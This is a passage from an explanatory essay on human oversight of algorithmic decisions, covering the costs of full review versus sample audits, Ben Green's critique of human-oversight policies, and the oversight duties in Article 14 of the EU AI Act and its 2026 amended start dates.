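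The formula adds up the harm of each item separately. This is reasonable for unrelated cases but less so for features, because the effect of deleting one depends on which others remain. The harm H of a single feature is also hard to estimate in advance, but a team can calculate how large it would have to be for the screen to break even. With the other inputs in the table, a spurious feature would have to do about $690 of harm over the life of the model.

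### When a sample is enough

In a sample audit, reviewers read a random part of the queue to monitor the error rate. They correct the errors they find, but the main purpose is to notice when something has gone wrong with the model.

Suppose the model in the queue normally gets 2% of its decisions wrong, but a change in the data occasionally raises this to 15% until someone repairs it. Each day, the team can read either all 200 cases or a random 20 of them.

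| | Read all 200 | Read 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit on a normal day | −$1,948 | −$195 |
| Net benefit on a bad day | +$5,540 | +$554 |

The sample contains 100 cases over five days. Reviewers will overturn about three of them in a normal week and about 12 in a bad one. If the team investigates whenever reviewers overturn eight or more, it will notice about nine in ten bad weeks and investigate needlessly about one week in 50.

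If full review reveals the problem at once and the audit reveals it after five days, the audit loses $4,986 a day compared with full review, or about $24,900 in total. The audit saves $1,753 on each normal day, so it is cheaper overall if the model runs normally for more than about 14 days between failures.

Auditing a sample of cases works because the errors in a bad week share a cause that the team can fix. Auditing one case in ten leaves nine-tenths of the individual errors uncorrected, so it is the wrong choice if each error is serious and has its own cause, as with a missed cancer. It is also slow to detect rare errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a team must audit about 300 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one error. If reviewers recognise only 70% of errors, the team needs about 430 cases for the same chance of catching one.

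Sampling is less useful in a feature screen. The whole review costs $3,000. To rule out a spurious share above the 3.6% break-even point, the expert would have to read about 80 features and find none spurious.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

None of these calculations settles who is responsible when a reviewed decision turns out to be wrong. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green's argument against relying on such policies runs as follows:

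1. The policies treat human oversight of individual decisions as a safeguard that makes it acceptable for governments to use algorithms when the stakes are high.
2. This safeguard works only if the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Overseers mostly can't. People reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice, explanations can increase their trust in wrong outputs, and training does not eliminate automation bias.
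4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without correcting them.
5. They also move the blame from those who chose the system to the person who operates it.

A Wisconsin court case shows how human discretion can give false reassurance. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be accurate.

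A wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match is one example of this shift of blame. The police chief blamed the investigators' poor work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concludes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. The claim that overseers mostly fail is the most open to dispute. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and radiologists have spared many women an unnecessary recall. Green also leaves open how far better procedures could improve oversight, and the gain from judging first suggests that they can. But the conclusion requires only that nobody can assume overseers succeed without testing them, which the trials with planted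 errors support.

One reply to Green is that human review gives affected people someone to appeal to. Someone refused a benefit often knows facts that the records lack, so a reviewer who hears from them has better evidence than one who only checks the algorithm's output. A reviewer with the authority to reverse the decision also owes them reasons, whether or not the review improves accuracy.

Green argues that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know about the right or lack the means to use it. Remedies can also be slow, and reviewers may make decisions worse by overriding the algorithm.

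The reply about appeals is still reasonable, but it supports a well-staffed appeals office more than a person who approves every decision. Appeals also cannot help people who do not know there is anything to appeal, such as a patient for whom no alarm sounded or someone affected by the deletion of a feature they have never heard of.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a legal version of the safeguard that Green criticises. It obliges the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

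- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

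Knowing about automation bias offers little protection on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in evaluating a model's output, and flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could produce evidence of effectiveness by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch, which would also meet part of Green's demand. An expert screen of features does not satisfy Article 14, because it takes place before the system is in use.

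The start dates changed in 2026. The amending act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postpones most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III, which contains Article 14 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).
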